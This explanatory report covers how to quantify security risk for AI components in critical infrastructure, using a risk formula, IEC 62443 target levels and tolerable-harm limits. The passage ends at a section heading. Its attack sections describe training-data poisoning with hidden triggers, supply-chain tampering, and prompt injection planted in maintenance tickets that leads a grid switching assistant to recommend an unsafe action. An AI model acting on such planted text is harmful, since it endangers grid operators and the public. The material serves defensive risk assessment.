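# Quantifying information security risk for AI components within critical infrastructure systems

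## AI in critical infrastructure and the parts of a risk estimate

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure affects a society almost immediately, such as electricity, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in these sectors, counts a system as critical if its disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Operators have used statistical models for many years and now also use models trained on data to forecast demand, look for faults, tune processes and advise control-room staff. An AI component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from such a model, together with the data, software and connections the model depends on.

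Attackers can interfere with any of these components. Quantifying this risk means estimating how often attackers will target a component, how often they will succeed, and how often a successful attack will cause a serious failure of the service. An operator can use the resulting number to compare one component with another, or with a target level of security set in advance.

### Where the AI sits

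An infrastructure operator has information technology (IT), such as office computers for email, billing and documents, and operational technology (OT). CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, define OT in their joint guidance as programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. Examples are relays that disconnect a faulty power line and controllers that open valves in a water works. Faults in IT usually lead to lost data or money, while faults in OT can injure people or wreck equipment. Operators can seldom switch OT off to test or repair it. Thapa and colleagues add that much of the equipment is old and that control actions have to happen on time.

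Engineers often picture OT and IT as a stack of levels, the Purdue model, which runs from the devices that touch the physical process up to the business network. CISA and ASD's ACSC give examples of AI at each level:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
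| 2 | Supervision of one process, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble in live data |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, stored process data | Prediction of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows, threat detection across IT and OT data |

Forecasting is among the best documented uses of AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses a solar forecasting tool called Quartz Solar in its control room. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* says the tool uses satellite images and weather data to forecast up to 36 hours ahead, with updates every minute. Staff use the forecasts to decide how much generating capacity to hold in reserve. The developer, the non-profit Open Climate Fix, says in pv magazine's *AI powered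 solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) that the tool saves £30 million a year. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, is also moving its weather forecasting to AI tools. Its finance chief says in Reuters' *Les fournisseurs d'énergie NextEra et Santee Cooper migrent leurs systèmes existants* that if unforeseen weather leaves the company short of power, buying it on the spot market can cost $100,000 an hour. This figure gives some idea of what a bad forecast can cost, regardless of what caused the error.

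Process optimisation means choosing settings or schedules that do the same work at lower cost. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports $20 million saved by optimising dispatch, which is the decision about which power plants run and how much power each produces. Anomaly detectors learn the normal pattern of equipment readings or network traffic and raise an alarm when something departs from it.

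Language-model assistants are newer. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, began a pilot of an assistant for reviewing requests to take power lines and plants out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* described a purely advisory tool that would flag odd requests, look up procedures and past cases, and recommend next steps. It has since gone into production. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that cooperating agents now go through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at the vendor, so the performance figures deserve some caution, though the deployment itself fits what the grid operator had planned.

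Other assistants would work closer to live operation. eGridGPT, described in slides from the American energy laboratory NLR (*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025), combines language models with a simulated copy of the grid and advises control-room operators, who can face a thousand alarms an hour. Agents act as well as advise. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US standards institute NIST, lists agents that respond autonomously to cyber incidents among the systems that infrastructure may use.

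Sources disagree about how far this has gone. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly in the business network, often working on data exported from OT. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, sees AI moving out of supporting roles and into the control loop, the cycle in which a system measures a physical process and acts on it. Lee heads Dragos, a company that sells OT security, and neither the British nor the Californian deployment reaches the control loop. Outsiders have no full inventory to check these accounts against. Connecticut's attorney general asked for a review in October 2026 because the extent of AI use by the state's utilities is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). A month earlier, New York's regulator had ordered utilities to report on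 their AI twice a year. An official quoted in WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) called the possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems "a new risk category".

### How attackers compromise a component

A component is compromised once an attacker has altered, misled, disabled or copied it. Some attacks begin long before the component enters service. An attacker who can write to the training data can poison it by planting examples that train the model to give a wrong response. Thapa and colleagues point out that a poisoned model may pass ordinary validation, because the wrong response appears only with a particular trigger, which the test data may not contain. An attacker can also tamper with a model file, a software library or an update at the supplier, and every operator who installs it then installs the same weakness.

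Once the component is running, an attacker can leave the model intact and falsify its inputs, for instance by shifting sensor readings just enough to distort a forecast or make an intrusion look like normal traffic. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. They take in commands and reference material as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a maintenance ticket can act as a command. Denial of service is a cruder attack that floods the component with requests or cuts its connections, and it does most harm where staff are no longer used to working without the component.

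Model theft differs from other attacks because the stolen model keeps working as before. Attackers may copy the model's files or query it until they can train an imitation. Thapa and colleagues note that an imitation helps attackers find inputs that will fool the original. Theft alone will rarely cause an outage, but it can make a later attack more likely to succeed.

The same paper describes a hypothetical attack on a company that runs high-voltage lines. The company has an assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator on duty is tired and short of time, and accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Neighbouring systems come under stress, while other tools reuse the same false information and delay the diagnosis. The model need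 not be faulty, since a faithful summary of a corrupted manual would be enough to produce the unsafe recommendation.

### Attacks, errors and the place of the model

AI components can also go wrong without an attacker. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of drift, in which a model loses accuracy as conditions move away from its training data, and of hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible falsehoods. Even a model that is working well makes some errors. NESO reported that in the project behind Britain's solar tool, the best national forecast for up to two hours ahead was off by 233 megawatts on average, compared with 650 for the model then in use. Interactions between models and people can also cause problems. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, from the American policy institute RAND, describes thousands of grid simulations in which overall performance began to decline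 as more operators adopted AI, because those without it struggled to understand the others' actions.

An attack may look exactly like an ordinary forecast error but still needs a separate risk estimate. Ordinary errors fall in both directions and at all hours, whereas an attacker can try to push every forecast the same way on the evening when reserves are lowest. An operator can measure ordinary error from past records, but those records are a poor guide to the errors an attacker could cause.

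The two are also hard to tell apart afterwards. Lee argues that too many operators collect so little data from their OT that they cannot determine whether a cyberattack, a malfunction or a human mistake caused an incident. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". If so, some attacks are probably recorded as equipment faults, and attack rates estimated from those records will be too low.

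The risk from a model depends as much on where it is used as on the model itself. In a worked example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a model that predicts generator failures supports maintenance planning, and the risk they list is that the company replaces equipment too early. If the same model controlled the breaker, the switch that cuts the generator off from the grid, a false prediction could take the generator out of service in seconds, because nobody would read the output before it took effect. The model would be no easier to fool than before. A developer's test of how well a model resists manipulation is therefore useful evidence about the model, but it cannot serve as a risk figure for a power station.

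### The formula

CISA and ASD's ACSC follow NIST in treating risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are. For attacks on an AI component, the first half of that combination breaks down into a chain:

**r = λ × p × g**

The attack rate λ (lambda) is the expected number of serious attempts per year against the component. The success probability p is the chance that one attempt compromises it. The consequence probability g is the chance that a compromise gets past the remaining safeguards and causes a serious failure. The operator has to define a serious failure first, for example as the loss of supply to a stated number of customers for a stated number of hours. The product r = λpg is the expected number of such failures per year through this component.

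Suppose a component faces two serious attempts a year, one attempt in ten compromises it, and one compromise in twenty causes the failure. Then r = 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01 failures a year, or one a century on average. Multiplying r by the average loss per failure gives the expected yearly loss. If that average is $30 million, the expected yearly loss is $300,000, but a single $30 million loss might bankrupt a company that could afford $300,000 every year.

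The probability p is conditional on an attempt and g on a compromise, so multiplying them does not require the stages to be independent. However, p must be averaged over attempts and g over compromises. If half of all attempts come from amateurs, with p = 0.02 and g = 0.01, and half from experts, with p = 0.4 and g = 0.3, then averaging both over attempts gives 0.21 and 0.155. Their product is about 0.033 failures per attempt. The true figure is 0.060, because experts cause nearly all the compromises and are also more likely to turn a compromise into a failure. An analyst can avoid this mistake by calculating r separately for each group of attackers and adding the results.

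Where the model sits in the system mainly affects g. If the generator model's output controls a breaker instead of feeding a maintenance report, g may rise from almost zero to almost one, while p need not change. Human approval, limits on what the component may do and a fallback to manual operation also affect g. Training a model to resist manipulation affects p, and taking a component off the public internet should reduce λ.

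These terms have slightly different meanings for a detector, because its job is to stop attacks on other things. Here λ counts the intrusions it must catch, and p is the chance that it misses one. In this case p includes ordinary misses as well as those caused by deception, because an attacker is present either way. The factor g is the chance that a missed intrusion causes the failure. With no detector, p = 1.

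### An invented distributor

A hypothetical electricity distributor delivers power from the high-voltage grid to the homes and businesses of one region. It has three AI components.

A load-forecasting model predicts electricity demand over the coming hours and the next day. Staff use its forecasts to decide how much power to buy and how to configure the network. An attacker would probably attack the model through its weather feeds, its meter readings or the archive the company uses to retrain it. A false forecast causes harm only if it goes unnoticed as the actual load comes in and leaves the company short of power at a bad time.

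An anomaly detector monitors the control network, which carries commands to the substations. Its λ is the number of intruders who reach that network, and an intruder it misses may be only one or two steps from the breakers.

The third component is an assistant built on a language model. It reads alarms, network diagrams, procedures and maintenance tickets, and recommends switching actions (which breakers to open or close to isolate a fault or reroute power). It cannot operate any equipment itself. A human operator approves or rejects each recommendation, and interlocks in the substations block some dangerous combinations even if the operator approves them. Any text the assistant reads is a possible way in for an attacker, and g depends heavily on how often a busy operator rejects a bad recommendation that looks reasonable. If the company later let the assistant operate the breakers directly,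 λ and p might stay the same while g rose sharply.

A failure in one of the three components can also affect another. For example, an intruder whom the detector misses could alter the tickets that the assistant reads.

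## What a target security level is

Before buying or configuring a component, an operator has to decide how much protection it needs. For industrial control systems, operators usually express that decision in the terms of IEC 62443, a series of standards from the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The series grades protection from 1 to 4 by the kind of attacker the system should withstand. A grade is not a probability, so an operator with a level 3 system still does not know r, the expected number of serious failures per year.

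### Zones, levels and vectors

The analyst first divides the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled channel between zones. Braband (2016) explains in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* that every device, program and operator belongs to exactly one zone. Zones are an analytical tool and need not match the physical network. The ERTMS Users Group's *ERORAT Guideline* (2025) for European railways notes that firewalls and separate subnetworks implement only part of what a zone requires.

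The four levels describe attackers by their means, resources, skills and motivation:

| Level | What the zone should withstand | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means | Few | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
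| 4 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

The series also sorts protective measures into seven groups, the foundational requirements:

1. Identification and authentication control (IAC): establishing who or what is connecting.
2. Use control (UC): limiting what each user may do.
3. System integrity (SI): preventing manipulation of data and components.
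4. Data confidentiality (DC): keeping sensitive information from outsiders.
5. Restricted data flow (RDF): allowing only approved traffic between zones.
6. Timely response to events (TRE): noticing security events and reacting in time.
7. Resource availability (RA): keeping the system supplied and running.

Part 3-3 of the series lists the requirements for each level. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) reproduces those for human users. At level 1, the system must be able to identify and authenticate everyone who logs in. Level 2 adds a unique identity for each person. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token, for anyone who connects over an untrusted network, and level 4 requires it on all networks.

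A zone may need strong integrity and only modest confidentiality, so an analyst can set a separate level for each of the seven requirements and write the result as a vector. Braband gives (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2) as an example. With four levels for each requirement, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible vectors, and many pairs cannot be ranked. For example, (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1) is higher than (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) in five positions and lower in two.

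The same notation is used for three kinds of security level. The target level (SL-T) is the level the zone needs, as determined by the risk assessment. The capability level (SL-C) is the highest level a product or system can provide when properly configured. The achieved level (SL-A) is the level the installation actually provides. A controller with a capability of 3 may achieve only 1 if the installer leaves its password checks switched off. A zone meets its target when SL-A is at least as high as SL-T in all seven positions, and a surplus in one position cannot make up for a shortfall in another. If a zone falls short, the operator must compensate with further measures, such as physical barriers or organisational rules, according to Braband (2017) in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*.

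### From the system boundary to SL-T

Part 3-2 of the series describes how to determine the target. Its current international edition is IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), and Singapore Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) is a national edition with the same scope.

The analyst first defines the system's boundary and lists every access point. For the hypothetical distributor's switching assistant, the boundary includes the language model, its servers, the procedures and diagrams it searches, and the links that bring in alarms and maintenance tickets.

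In an initial assessment, the analyst then looks for the worst thing that could happen if an attacker compromised the system. The analyst sets the likelihood to one, so only the consequences count. For the assistant, the worst case might be a switching action that blacks out part of a city.

Next the analyst partitions the system. IEC requires business assets to be separated from control assets, and has further rules on separating safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through external networks. The assistant fits these rules badly because it reads alarms from the control network and tickets from a business system. The distributor therefore puts it in its own zone. One conduit brings in tickets, another alarms and diagrams, and a third carries recommendations to the operator's screen.

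If the initial risk is higher than the owner tolerates, each zone and conduit needs a detailed assessment. The analyst lists threats and vulnerabilities, estimates consequences and likelihood as if there were no countermeasures, combines these estimates into an unmitigated risk, and sets the target security level (SL-T). After setting it, the analyst accounts for existing safeguards and calculates the residual risk. If that is still too high, the owner can add countermeasures, transfer the risk or accept it. The owner's management approves the result.

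Specialists disagree about how to set likelihood. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, some always set it to one because incident records are too poor to support a better estimate. Others estimate it conservatively from the skill and access an attack would require.

### A vector for the assistant's zone

IEC 62443-3-2 requires an analyst to set a target security level (SL-T) but does not prescribe a method. The ERTMS Users Group guideline provides one, and Europe's Rail's *SP SEC Detailed Risk Assessment 1.1 Released* (2026) lists it among its references. The guideline was written for railways, but its arithmetic would work equally well for a substation.

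A group of experts rates each threat for exposure and vulnerability, which together give its likelihood. They also rate its impact from D (lowest) to A (highest), separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. After the letters are converted to numbers, risk = likelihood + impact − 1, and a fixed table converts the risk into a level. In the guideline's example, a threat with likelihood 2 gets level 1 if its impact is D, level 2 if it is C and level 3 if it is A. The experts then decide which of the seven requirements could reduce each kind of impact, and assign the level to those requirements. The highest level assigned to each requirement becomes its target.

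Suppose the distributor finds three threats to its assistant, each with likelihood 2. An attacker could plant false text in a maintenance ticket (integrity impact A), use the assistant to read network diagrams (confidentiality impact C), or disable the assistant (availability impact C).

| Threat | IAC | UC | SI | DC | RDF | TRE | RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False text in tickets | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
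| Diagrams read | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant out of action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Highest** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **2** | **3** | **2** | **2** |

The target is SL-T = (3,3,3,2,3,2,2), and much of it rests on judgement. The experts judged that timely response (TRE) would not help against false tickets, because an operator may act on a bad recommendation within minutes. Other experts might think that an alarm could come in time, which would raise TRE to 3. The guideline also allows a single figure, the highest in the vector, but a single 3 would require the distributor to pay for more confidentiality and availability than its own analysis supports.

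The German railway standard that Braband describes starts from the attacker. Analysts score the attacker's resources and know-how, then use a table to convert the two scores into a provisional level. They subtract at most one in total if the attacker has to be on site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if it could do little harm to safety. An attacker with moderate resources and knowledge of the distributor's systems would score 3, and the score would stay at 3 if that attacker could plant tickets remotely and without trace and the result could endanger people. The standard fixes confidentiality and availability at 1 for all railway signalling, so the vector would be (3,3,3,1,3,3,1). This differs from the distributor's vector in three positions, and neither is higher overall. Two reasonable methods can therefore give the same component different targets.

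### The cyber risk reduction factor

An operator might prefer to derive the target security level from the amount of risk to be removed. The cyber risk reduction factor (CRRF) is the unmitigated risk divided by the tolerable risk. If a component would cause 0.1 serious failures a year without protection and the owner tolerates 0.001, the CRRF is 100.

The factor comes from a draft of part 3-2 that circulated for comment in August 2015. As Braband reports, the draft rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied them to get a risk R between 1 and 25, and took 4 as tolerable. It then set:

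**CRRF = R / 4**

**SL-T = min{4, ⌊CRRF − ¼⌋}**

The half-brackets mean rounding down. A risk of 4 gives level 0, 5 gives level 1, 16 gives level 3 and 20 gives level 4.

Braband objected that the draft gave no reason for choosing 4 as the tolerable risk, and that its formula produces one number where the rest of the series uses a vector. The draft also defined a level as an amount of risk reduction, while the other parts define it by type of attacker, and nothing connected the two definitions. The most basic objection is that the formula multiplies ratings that only put outcomes in order, so an impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Braband found that in a typical scheme of this kind, two scenarios with the same score could differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

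The draft failed its vote and the committee started again. The published 2020 edition has a step for determining SL-T and an annex of sample risk matrices, but the factor does not appear in its table of contents. Some guidance still uses the idea behind the factor. In an example from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, the analyst works out how far the likelihood must fall to become tolerable and assumes that each extra security level reduces it about tenfold. A 100-fold reduction would then require level 2.

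The objection about multiplication doesn't apply to this version, because the alliance's likelihood bands are actual frequencies, such as once in 1,000 to once in 10,000 years. Even adding ranks, as the railway guideline does, would make sense if every step on a scale stood for a tenfold change, because adding exponents multiplies the underlying quantities. However, the alliance presents the tenfold reduction as an assumption and gives no measurements for it. If each level reduced the likelihood only threefold, two levels would bring 0.1 failures a year down to 0.011, eleven times the tolerable figure.

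### Why a level is not a probability

Engineers who work with industrial equipment already know a four-step scale that does have numbers attached, the safety integrity level (SIL). It grades safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown, by how rarely they fail dangerously. For functions that act only on demand, the safety standard IEC 61508 allows a SIL 1 function to fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the range at SIL 4 is one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. PLCnext's *Security levels* points out that engineers can calculate a SIL from measured component failures and estimated rates of human error, while the causes of a security incident are much more varied.

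Braband finds no simple match between security levels and SILs, so security level 3 is not a direct counterpart of SIL 3. The scales do overlap at security level 1, which covers mistakes and foreseeable misuse that safety engineers have to deal with anyway. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of level 1's 41 requirements, and good practice usually meets another quarter.

The comparison fails at the higher levels because a security level does not include the attack rate. Suppose two zones both achieve level 2. Amateurs attack the first zone ten times a year, with a 1 percent chance of success each time, and specialists attack the second twice a year, with a 50 percent chance each time. The expected number of compromises is 0.1 a year in the first zone and 1 a year in the second. Level 2 correctly describes the protection in both zones, but it is not designed to stop specialists.

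The success probability p can also jump within hours when someone publishes a new vulnerability, whereas valves wear out at a rate that engineers can measure over years. Braband adds that targeted attacks are not random and that they exploit systematic flaws, which are present in every copy of the product. The meaning of a level also changes, since AI tools can give an attacker with generic skills some of the abilities that level 2 assumes such an attacker lacks.

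Braband concludes that analysts should avoid calculating security risks, and *The Notion of Security Risk* argues that probability is misplaced in this field. Their arguments are good reasons not to assign a probability to a product as if it were a failure rate. They are weaker reasons to avoid estimates entirely, because an operator with a limited budget still has to decide which component to protect first. Setting every likelihood to one doesn't help with that decision, since it treats an attack that needs little skill and one that needs a state's resources as equally likely. An estimate of p can be useful if analysts state which attackers it covers and when they made it.

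*Risk Assessments Considering Safety, Security, and Their Interdependencies in OT Environments* (Hollerer, Sauter and Kastner, 2022) maps scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used rating of software flaws, to security levels. It uses only the parts of the score that describe how easy a flaw is to exploit, which add up to between 1.6 and 5.8, and divides that range into four. The easiest attacks, from 4.5 upwards, correspond to security level 1, and the hardest, at 1.6 to 1.7, to level 4. The level 4 band is so narrow because an earlier study by the group found that industry was very unlikely to set that target. The boundaries therefore partly reflect industry habits and are not based on measured rates of successful attack.

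Hollerer and colleagues then add up the level of the attack, the level of the attacker, the SIL of the equipment, its importance to the business and the number of attacks the threat makes possible. The total helps rank threats, but it does not convert one scale into the other, since the sum of a security level of 3 and a SIL of 2 is not a level on either scale. A harder attack also raises the total, although harder attacks are usually rarer.

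### Authentic inputs that mislead

Suppose the distributor's assistant fully achieves its target. Everyone who writes a ticket logs in with a second proof of identity, each account has only the rights it needs, and nobody can change a ticket on its way to the assistant. An attacker then takes over a logged-in maintenance contractor's laptop and adds a sentence to a routine ticket saying that a certain line is dead and safe to earth. The ticket comes from an authorised account and arrives intact through an approved conduit. The assistant reads it and recommends the wrong switching action.

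The load-forecasting model has the same weakness. Authentication can confirm that a temperature reading came from the right weather station, and integrity checks that nobody altered it on the way, but the reading will still be false if someone has put a heater next to the sensor. Limits on plausible values catch gross errors, but a careful attacker will stay within them. False readings can affect a conventional controller too, but engineers can usually work out in advance how it will respond to each one, which they generally cannot do for a trained model with thousands of inputs.

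A stricter checklist would not close this gap, because nobody yet knows how to write the missing requirement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes reliable detection of adversarial content as an open research problem and judges the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It requires developers to isolate outside data until it passes automated checks and human review. A control room could hold back a new manual this way, but it could hardly hold back live alarms.

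Many industrial-automation experts are less worried. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, says that anyone who follows IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". Conduits carry only traffic the operator has explicitly allowed, so they block an AI component that tries to communicate outside its zone. A marketing manager at Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, says in the same article that AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage security. The article also cites an IBM study in which 13 percent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those organisations, 97 percent lacked proper access controls for AI.

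Reynolds is right about a large class of attacks. A compromised assistant in a well-built zone cannot send commands to breakers, pass diagrams to an outsider or spread malicious code to the next zone. These limits lower g, and blocking unneeded connections also lowers λ. The IBM figures suggest that many organisations have not yet taken these basic steps. However, the figures cover business systems, and breaches that used legitimate inputs are probably less likely to be discovered.

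But zoning cannot stop harm that travels along a permitted conduit. The assistant exists to send recommendations to the operator, and false recommendations take the same route as true ones, so blocking that route would make the assistant useless. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance calls relying on a strong outer perimeter a mistake. It gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that attacked industrial controllers after entering with the help of an insider who may not have known they were helping.

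How much protection zoning gives depends on what the permitted output can do. If the distributor's anomaly detector only listens to the network through a one-way link, an attacker who compromises it can silence an alarm but cannot use it to send a command. If a model controls a breaker directly, the conduit will deliver a dangerous command because commands are its permitted output. For the assistant, most of the remaining protection comes from the operator and the substation interlocks. The distributor needs an SL-T vector that sets how well the assistant is protected from intruders, and a separate target for what is allowed to happen when the assistant is wrong.

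### Three types of target

An attacker-class target requires the system to withstand every attacker in a specified class. In the formula, this means p should be close to zero for each of them. SL-T is a target of this type. An operator can set such a target without knowing how often attacks occur, which is very useful in practice, but the target doesn't limit what attackers outside the class can achieve.

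The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies the same approach to protecting AI models. Its "Security Level 5" comes from a scale that RAND published in 2024 and is not one step above level 4 of IEC 62443. It describes an attack by a top-priority state operation, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, is for the laboratories that develop the most advanced models and is meant to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029. Its measures include networks with no outside connection and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model. A utility would not build such a facility for a load forecaster, but it could benefit if its supplier did, since model theft makes later attacks easier.

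A failure-frequency target requires r ≤ B, where r is how often the serious failure happens and B is the risk budget, for example 0.01 failures a year. Unlike SL-T, it covers every kind of attacker and accounts for safeguards outside the component, such as the interlocks, but someone has to estimate λ, p and g.

A tail-loss target limits losses in the worst outcomes, usually by setting a ceiling on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a specified worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent. Suppose two components each have a 1 percent chance of causing a failure in any year, but one failure costs $1 million and the other $100 million. Both meet the same target for failure frequency. In the worst 5 percent of years, the average loss is $200,000 for the first component and $20 million for the second, so a ceiling of $10 million would rule out only the second.

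A numerical target also needs a rule for uncertainty, because a best estimate below the budget may be wrong. The usual rule is to compare the budget with a cautious estimate:

**U(r) ≤ B**

Here U(r) is the upper confidence bound on the residual risk at a stated confidence level, such as 95 percent. Given the evidence, the true risk is unlikely to exceed this bound. For a tail-loss target, the upper bound on CVaR replaces U(r).

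Suppose the distributor knows that its assistant will face two serious attempts a year and that one compromise in twenty would cause the failure. Testers make 30 realistic attempts to mislead the assistant, and none succeeds. The best estimates of p and r are both zero. But even if p were 0.095, all 30 attempts would fail in one series out of twenty, so the 95 percent upper bound on p is 0.095. The bound on r is then 2 × 0.095 × 0.05 = 0.0095 failures a year. The assistant meets a budget of 0.01 but not one of 0.005, which would require 59 attempts without a success.

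In practice λ and g are also uncertain, and the bound has to allow for that. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance warns that assessments that leave out uncertainty can lead to dangerous decisions. No tester has ever misled the assistant, but if the distributor cannot rule out four attempts a year instead of two, the bound rises to 0.019, which exceeds even the looser budget.

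## How much risk is tolerable and who decides

Testing can help show whether a component meets its risk budget B, but someone has to choose B first, and that choice depends on how much harm people should have to accept. Safety regulators and electricity planners set limits on harm long before attacks on AI were a concern. Because their limits apply to a harm, such as a death or an hour without power, they can also be used when the cause is a compromised AI component.

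### Existing limits on harm

Individual risk is the chance that an activity kills a particular person in a given year. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published limits for it in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who bear it in the wider interest of society. HSE regards any risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

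Between the upper and lower limits, companies must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They have to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine. It deliberately favours safety, since a safeguard that costs slightly more than its benefit is still compulsory. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested that before a company could reject a safeguard, its cost might have to reach twice the benefit where the risk to the public was low, and ten times where it was high.

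An individual limit treats one accident that kills 100 people like 100 accidents that kill one person each. Many governments consider the single accident worse, so they also use frequency–casualty curves, which plot F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. HSE gives one point on such a curve, which is that an accident that kills 50 or more at a single major industrial site should happen less than once in 5,000 years. A 2004 Dutch decree on hazardous plants gave a whole line as a guide value, F(N) = 10⁻³/N² for ten deaths or more, so accidents with ten times as many deaths should be a hundred times rarer.

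Electricity planners limit loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), the expected number of hours a year in which supply falls short of demand. In 2013 the British government set a standard of three hours a year by comparing the cost of more power stations with the cost of shortages. An extra kilowatt of capacity cost about £47 a year, and each kilowatt-hour not supplied cost customers about £17. Extra capacity was therefore worth paying for until the expected shortfall fell to 47/17 ≈ 2.8 hours a year, which the government rounded to three. The standard covers national shortages of generation, so it doesn't directly bind a local distributor.

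These limits can give very different budgets for the same failure. Suppose the hypothetical distributor defines a serious failure as a ten-hour blackout in 150,000 homes. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home has a 1 in 100 chance of dying in it, and there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the blackout kills 50 people or more. With r as the number of such blackouts a year:

- The individual limit requires 0.01r ≤ 0.0001, so r ≤ 0.01.
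- HSE's limit for 50 deaths, if a regulator applied it to blackouts, would require 0.01r ≤ 0.0002, so r ≤ 0.02.
- A limit of three hours a year, borrowed from the national standard, would require 10r ≤ 3, so r ≤ 0.3.

A limit on average hours alone would allow such a blackout about every three years. The distributor has to meet the strictest limit, 0.01 a year, or one blackout a century. That limit covers blackouts from every cause, including storms and ageing cables, so the AI components can account for only part of it.

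### Losses that fall on others

The British government based its standard on what customers lose in a blackout. A company that counts only its own losses in the same calculation will tolerate more failures, because most of the losses fall on people who have no say in its security budget.

If each of the 150,000 homes would have used one kilowatt, a ten-hour blackout leaves 1,500 megawatt-hours undelivered. At $20,000 per megawatt-hour, customers lose $30 million. Suppose the distributor has to pay $3 million of that in compensation and has no other losses. Suppose also that its yearly spending on security doubles each time it halves r. The yearly figures, in thousands of dollars, are then:

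| Blackouts per year (r) | Security | Company's expected loss | Company's total | Everyone's expected loss | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | 120 | 145 | 1,200 | 1,225 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 60 | **110** | 600 | 650 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 30 | 130 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 15 | 215 | 150 | **350** |
| 0.0025 | 400 | 7.5 | 407.5 | 75 | 475 |

The company's costs are lowest at 0.02 blackouts a year, and the costs to everyone are lowest at 0.005. Even with correct accounts, the company would therefore choose a blackout rate four times as high as its customers should want and twice as high as the individual limit allows. If it could choose any blackout rate r, with security costing k/r and each blackout costing it L, its total cost k/r + rL would be lowest at r = √(k/L). Leaving nine tenths of the loss to others multiplies that rate by √10, or about 3.2.

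An ALARP rule that counted all losses would require the company to reduce its risk from 0.01 to 0.005, because an extra $100,000 a year would prevent $150,000 of expected losses. The next halving would cost $200,000 and prevent $75,000, so the cost would be 2.7 times the benefit. The company and its regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that cost is grossly disproportionate.

A regulator can also shift more of the loss back to the company by making it pay fines and compensation. This works for moderate losses. But a company with $200 million in assets cannot pay for a $2 billion blackout, so the threat of liability does little to make it prepare for the worst events.

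Even within a company, it may be unclear who decides. At a workshop with infrastructure operators and officials, one participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives toss to one another (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*).

### Starting from unacceptable consequences

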